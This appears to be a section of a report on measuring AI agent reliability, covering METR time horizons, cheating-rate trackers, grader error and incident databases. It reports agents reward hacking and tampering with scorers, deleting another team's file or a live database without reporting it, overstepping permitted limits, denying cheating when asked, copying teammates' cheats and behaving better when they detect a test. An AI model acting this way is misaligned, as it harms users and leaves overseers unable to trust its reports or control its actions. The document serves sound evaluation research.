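METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times skilled people took when they completed the task. The agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It describes how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works.

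*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

A 50% success rate doesn't show how reliably an agent can repeat a task. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the last group, pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts, would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had succeeded half the time on every task.

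Time horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). In February 2026, METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and about one hour at 80%. The true gap may be somewhat smaller. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it was very unsure of both figures.

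Extending the fitted curve from GPT-5's two horizons would put its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would need many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the extrapolation. It found, on 228 tasks and 26 models, that difficulty for AI hardly differs between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, so a slight change in an agent's success rate can move its horizon a long way in that range. Even at a 99% horizon, the 1% failure rate would be 50 times the limit that Pai derived for missing an airport sign.

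Judged by the four questions from the first section, the horizon is a poor safety metric. It counts every run that doesn't pass as the same kind of failure, whether the agent gave up or deleted someone's files. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that in METR's November tests, its staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

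Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's 80% horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred METR's figures from a broader capability index.

The unit of exposure is one attempt at a task. To convert a horizon into failures per week, a company would need to know its own mix of tasks, called an operational profile.

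The uncertainty METR reports grew as models approached the limits of its older tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that treating the human data differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The horizon is therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of whether one is ready for a particular job.

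### Gray Swan's cheating rates

An agent can also pass a task's checks by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

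*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of cheating by agents, with scenarios in 11 environments. Each agent attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

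This measure tracks hazards more closely than task failure does, because it counts actions that can harm other people even when the agent appears to have succeeded. But it gives every cheat the same weight and leaves out harm an agent causes by mistake.

The average also gives each scenario the same weight, regardless of how common it is in practice. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If half of a company's tasks resembled that scenario, the agent would cheat in about 10% of all the company's tasks.

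Having only 25 scenarios limits the precision more than the number of runs does. Suppose someone drew 25 scenarios at random from an agent's future work and it never cheated in any of them. At 95% confidence, situations in which it always cheats could still make up as much as 11% of that work, and repeating the same 25 scenarios a thousand times would not change this. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for that, so the tracker is already useful for choosing between those two models.

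A low failure rate in one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its permitted limits more often than two earlier OpenAI models in its simulated cybersecurity tests.

### Why agents are harder to assess than detectors

Engineers can describe a car's operational design domain by its roads, weather and light. The field has no agreed equivalent for an agent that accepts any request a customer can type, and no agreed unit of exposure for measuring how often the agent fails. If an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 tool calls and uses 50 calls per task, it breaks a rule in about 5% of tasks. A developer could report either rate, but the two can rank agents differently, because an agent that needs fewer calls might break rules more often per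 call and still break them in fewer tasks.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Pass@k is the wrong measure when a failed attempt can cause such damage, because a later success doesn't restore the data. To prevent the damage, a runtime monitor would have to stop the action before it took effect.

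Graders also make mistakes. A person can label a pedestrian in a picture fairly easily, but judging an agent may mean reading hundreds of steps. If a language-model judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs would get a measured rate of 2.9%. An agent that breaks it in 0.1% of runs would get 2.1%, because almost all the flagged runs would be false positives. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full airline benchmark with the 26 tasks that had correct answers, and nearly all agents scored better on predictability and safety on those 26. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that the ranking of agents can also change with the judge and the sample of tasks.

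People can check the flagged runs, as NIST did in a review of cheating on agent benchmarks. This removes false alarms, but the reviewers may still have missed some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for those opportunities, but not for cheats that nobody planned. Asking agents whether they cheated cannot replace these checks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most denied it when asked.

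Agents that work together can also copy each other, which breaks the assumption of independent runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests agents one at a time and then deploys them with a shared record could badly underestimate how often they will cheat.

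An agent may notice signs of a test in its instructions or surroundings, such as customer records that look invented. If it then follows rules that it would otherwise break, the test will underestimate its violation rate in real work, and repeating the test will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Developers could check for this by comparing the violation rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of real work, using the same graders for both.

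### Incidents in actual use

Public data from deployment are mostly counts. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub. A language model classified 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

Like the FDA's reports on medical devices, these figures don't include the number of uses. The rate of severe cases would be about one in 8,000 if the 121 cases came from a million tasks, and one in eight million if they came from a billion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes its incidents in more detail, but it also omits the number of tasks, and 18 of the incidents come from METR's own evaluations. In 25 incidents the agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. None of the agents effectively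 disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its researchers' agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This success rate doesn't distinguish a task that someone had to finish by hand from one in which the agent did damage.

A company that deploys an agent has the denominator needed to calculate a rate of severe violations, because its logs record every task. It could draw 3,000 tasks at random and have people check them for such violations. If the reviewers could reliably recognise a severe violation and found none, the 3/p rule would support a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At 10,000 tasks a day, that bound still allows up to ten severe violations daily on average.
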